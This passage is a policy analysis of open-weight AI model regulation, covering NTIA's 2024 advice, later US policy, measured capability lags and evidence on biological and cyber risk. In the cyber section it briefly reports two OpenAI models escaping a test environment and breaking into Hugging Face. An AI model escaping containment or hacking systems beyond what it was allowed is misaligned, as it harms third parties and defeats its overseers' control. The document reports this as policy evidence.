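- **Open models help defenders.** NTIA cited Security-BERT, a threat-detection model built on an open one. It also conceded that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.
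- **Closed models are not safe either.** MIRI itself pointed out that the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked, as had those of a Mistral model. Companies were still making this argument in July 2026, in an open letter with 235 corporate signatories that Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes. But a leak is a reason to guard dangerous weights more carefully, and does not make it any safer to publish them.

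A technical solution might remove much of the disagreement. MIRI called research on "self-destructing" models promising. Developers train these models to be particularly hard to fine-tune for specified harmful tasks. This might make it safe to release a model that lacks dangerous abilities, but it would not help with one that already has them. NTIA also raised the possibility of weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release, but said that researchers had only a limited understanding of how well safeguards work.

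### Weights or harmful uses

Venzke wanted the government to regulate how people use AI, but not the publication of weights. If an employer uses a model that discriminates against minority applicants, civil rights law can hold the employer responsible. Databricks similarly wanted to place legal duties on the companies that deploy models, especially for high-risk uses. This approach preserves the benefits of openness and also covers closed models.

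It depends on being able to find the person responsible and punish or deter them. That is realistic for employers, lenders and police forces, which were the ACLU's main concern. It is harder with anonymous people who make sexual images of their classmates, and the Working Group warned that releasing weights makes it more difficult to identify those who misuse a model. It is close to hopeless with a hostile government or someone trying to start a pandemic, the cases MIRI and Withers had in mind, so the two sides were often proposing remedies for different harms.

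Restrictions on weights also have gaps, because they don't address models released by foreign developers or discrimination by a company using a closed model. So there is a good case for regulating uses wherever the law can reach the user, and for considering controls on weights only for the few dangers where it can't. Venzke objected to "flat bans" and "blanket restrictions". That objection is compatible with the Working Group's short delays before the riskiest releases, but much harder to reconcile with MIRI's demand that developers first be confident of causing no significant harm.

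## What became of the monitoring plan, and how has the evidence changed?

The US government has carried out part of NTIA's plan. It tests some open-weight models and publishes how far they trail closed ones. But it does not appear to have published risk thresholds, and the review process it created for advanced models in 2026 reportedly excludes open-weight models. Open-weight models have turned out to trail closed ones by only months, and the evidence that they pose marginal risk in cybersecurity has become much stronger.

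### What survived the change of government

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its report. The report was only advice, so it contained nothing to repeal, but the revocation ended the order's requirement that developers of the largest models tell the government about their safety tests. That requirement was the main compulsory source of information the monitoring plan could have used.

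A week earlier, Biden's Commerce Department had issued an export rule on AI. The rule barred companies from sending the weights of the most powerful closed models to countries such as China but exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. This was consistent with NTIA's advice, but oddly, a company that could not send such weights to a Chinese customer could still post them online for everyone. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

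*America's AI Action Plan*, which the new administration published in July 2025, left the decision to release weights to the developer. It called for "a supportive environment for open models", partly because of their geostrategic value. NTIA had declined in 2024 to make promoting openness its main recommendation, but the plan gave it the job of encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

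Government testing continued after the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Action Plan calls for CAISI to evaluate advanced models, including foreign ones, for national security risks. CAISI has since published evaluations of several open-weight models, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. Two months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated that Moonshot AI model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, though still behind the leading American models.

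CAISI's best-timed evaluation was of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, while the weights were still private, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found the model significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the most recent closed models. NTIA had wanted this kind of evidence before a release, but CAISI had no power to stop this one.

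These evaluations all cover Chinese models. They provide useful evidence about open weights, but the choice of models suggests the government is more worried about China than about openness.

### A review process that leaves out open weights

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

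Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would not cover open models. Sources in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) agreed, but said the government might add them later.

There is a practical case for the exemption. A voluntary American process has little influence over Chinese developers, and reviewing the best closed models first gives the early warning NTIA wanted. But the exemption leaves out American developers of open-weight models, who might have cooperated and whose releases nobody can reverse.

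The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government has set any thresholds. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. NTIA had proposed that officials keep a list of indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each risk. No federal agency appears to have published such a list for open weights, and developers without access to the framework cannot use any thresholds it contains.

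The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. If that is right, the government now treats some closed models more strictly than open-weight ones, the opposite of what open-source advocates feared in 2024.

Separately, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese open-weight models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered using its Entity List of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions.

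In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to remove. Their recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models are running in American systems. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers on 2 December not to cut off access to open-weight models.

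### How far open-weight models are behind

The best-known measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

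"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, so under the stricter test it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but not with Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

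Even six months may be too short. Epoch warned that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that companies sometimes don't release their best closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates the first problem. The Chinese open-weight model scored 75% on a public software benchmark, 12 points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 87%. On a benchmark that CAISI had kept private, it scored 42%, 19 points below Claude's 61%.

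Government testers have made their own estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models' cyber abilities on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's cyber index to assess GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

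| Measurement | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
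| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the cyber lag, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had since narrowed. Barry's estimate is slightly longer, but the two groups used different tests, so the difference does not show that the lag has widened again.

MIRI's 2024 estimate that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about two years was therefore much too long, even when it was made. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. MIRI had compared a single pair of models, which it acknowledged was naive. It measured the time until one particular open-weight model matched GPT-3.5, but an earlier one may have come close. MIRI also suggested that open-weight models might match the closed models of March 2024 by early 2026. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than the November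 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The mistake does little to help MIRI's opponents, because a shorter lag gives officials less time to act and so strengthens the case for precautions before release. Withers had expected the lag to grow, but on Epoch's figures it has grown by only about a month. NTIA's lead time for making policy is now roughly four to eight months, and the House committees took seven months just to investigate and write their report.

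### Help with weapons

NTIA wrote in 2024 that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Developers of closed models no longer assume this about their own products. MIRI had said in its March 2024 comment that models were at level 2 on Anthropic's safety scale and that level 3 was probably close. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic technical knowledge significant help with such weapons. Two months later OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk.

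Both companies described these decisions as precautions, and neither had shown that its model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. So the classifications do not prove that NTIA's statement is now false, but repeating it about current models would require new evidence.

They are also the kind of leading indicator NTIA wanted the government to watch. In July 2025, two months after Claude Opus 4 came out, the Chinese company Alibaba released an open-weight version of its Qwen3 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on Epoch AI's general index. The score does not show that Qwen3 matched Opus 4 on biology, but it gave the government good reason to check.

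In August 2025, OpenAI tested marginal risk directly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. It remained weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of the open-weight models already available. This suggests that the release carried low marginal risk. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and by April 2026 the best open-weight models were well ahead of gpt-oss on Epoch's index.

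The evidence shows that the biological risks of AI in general have become more worrying since 2024, but it is still unclear how much open weights add to them. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 do not settle this, because although the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

### Cyberattacks

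The largest jumps in cyber ability have come from closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest gains AISI had seen since it began testing, and prompted international warnings. AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts.

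Both models are closed, so these gains are an early warning rather than direct evidence of the marginal risk of open weights. At a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026. However, AISI cautioned in July that past lags do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

Closed models have also provided evidence of danger from AI, though not of danger from releasing weights. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company counted 17,600 hacking actions over about five days, according to The Daily Signal.

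The strongest evidence of marginal risk concerns GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners and then released the weights for almost any use. This is close to the "precautionary friction" that the AI Policy and Governance Working Group proposed in 2024. A short delay offers limited protection, because although Z.ai could use the time to improve its safeguards, the House Homeland Security Committee estimated that an attacker could remove them with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

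GLM-5.3 has a good claim to meet all three of NTIA's conditions for marginal risk:

- **Compared with closed models.** OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their best models for security exploits. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 anonymously.
- **Compared with other technology.** Developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so attackers have a short time to work out what the flaw was. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A search engine cannot do that.
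- **Compared with weights already available.** In CAISI's test of exploit building, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model had reached a level comparable to Mythos Preview. If so, the release of GLM-5.3 was a large step beyond GLM-5.2.

The last comparison is the least certain, because the report came from a competitor and the House committees did not name it. In 2024 NTIA expected open weights to help attackers most with phishing and similar tricks in the near term, but two years later, according to the report, an open-weight model could write exploits.

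Evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. The House committees pointed to breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that attackers use open-weight models, but not that the attack would have failed without them.

Cost is a clearer sign of marginal risk. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but that may not deter an attacker who can make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Anthropic's models.

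The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI-enhanced defences. AISI wrote that its measurements of the lag underscore that advice. These defences would help against both open and closed models, which fits NTIA's view that measures other than restricting weights can work better. But AISI also warned that defenders have only a short time to prepare.

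### Research, defence and business

The benefits have to meet the same conditions as the risks, and the evidence for them has also improved since 2024. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. NTIA had predicted such uses and argued that defenders need lawful access to models capable of attacks so that they can imitate their opponents realistically.

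Neither example shows that the work required an open model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thought this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. That is a problem for defenders, but it is partly due to how slowly hospitals change, and better closed models will not fix it.

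The benefit to research is clearer. AISI says that some safety research requires access to weights, including some work by its own model transparency team. This meets NTIA's first condition almost by definition, although the kind of controlled access MIRI proposed might provide some of the same benefit for the most dangerous models.

Open weights also benefit businesses. Microsoft (2026) argued in an August letter that they let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this, as do most of the companies making the argument. The House committees' evidence is more persuasive because the committees wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models, yet still found that American companies were adopting them for their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation.

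AISI's figures support the point about cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. But openness only partly explains the low prices. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend on state investment and subsidised computing, and some of their newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.
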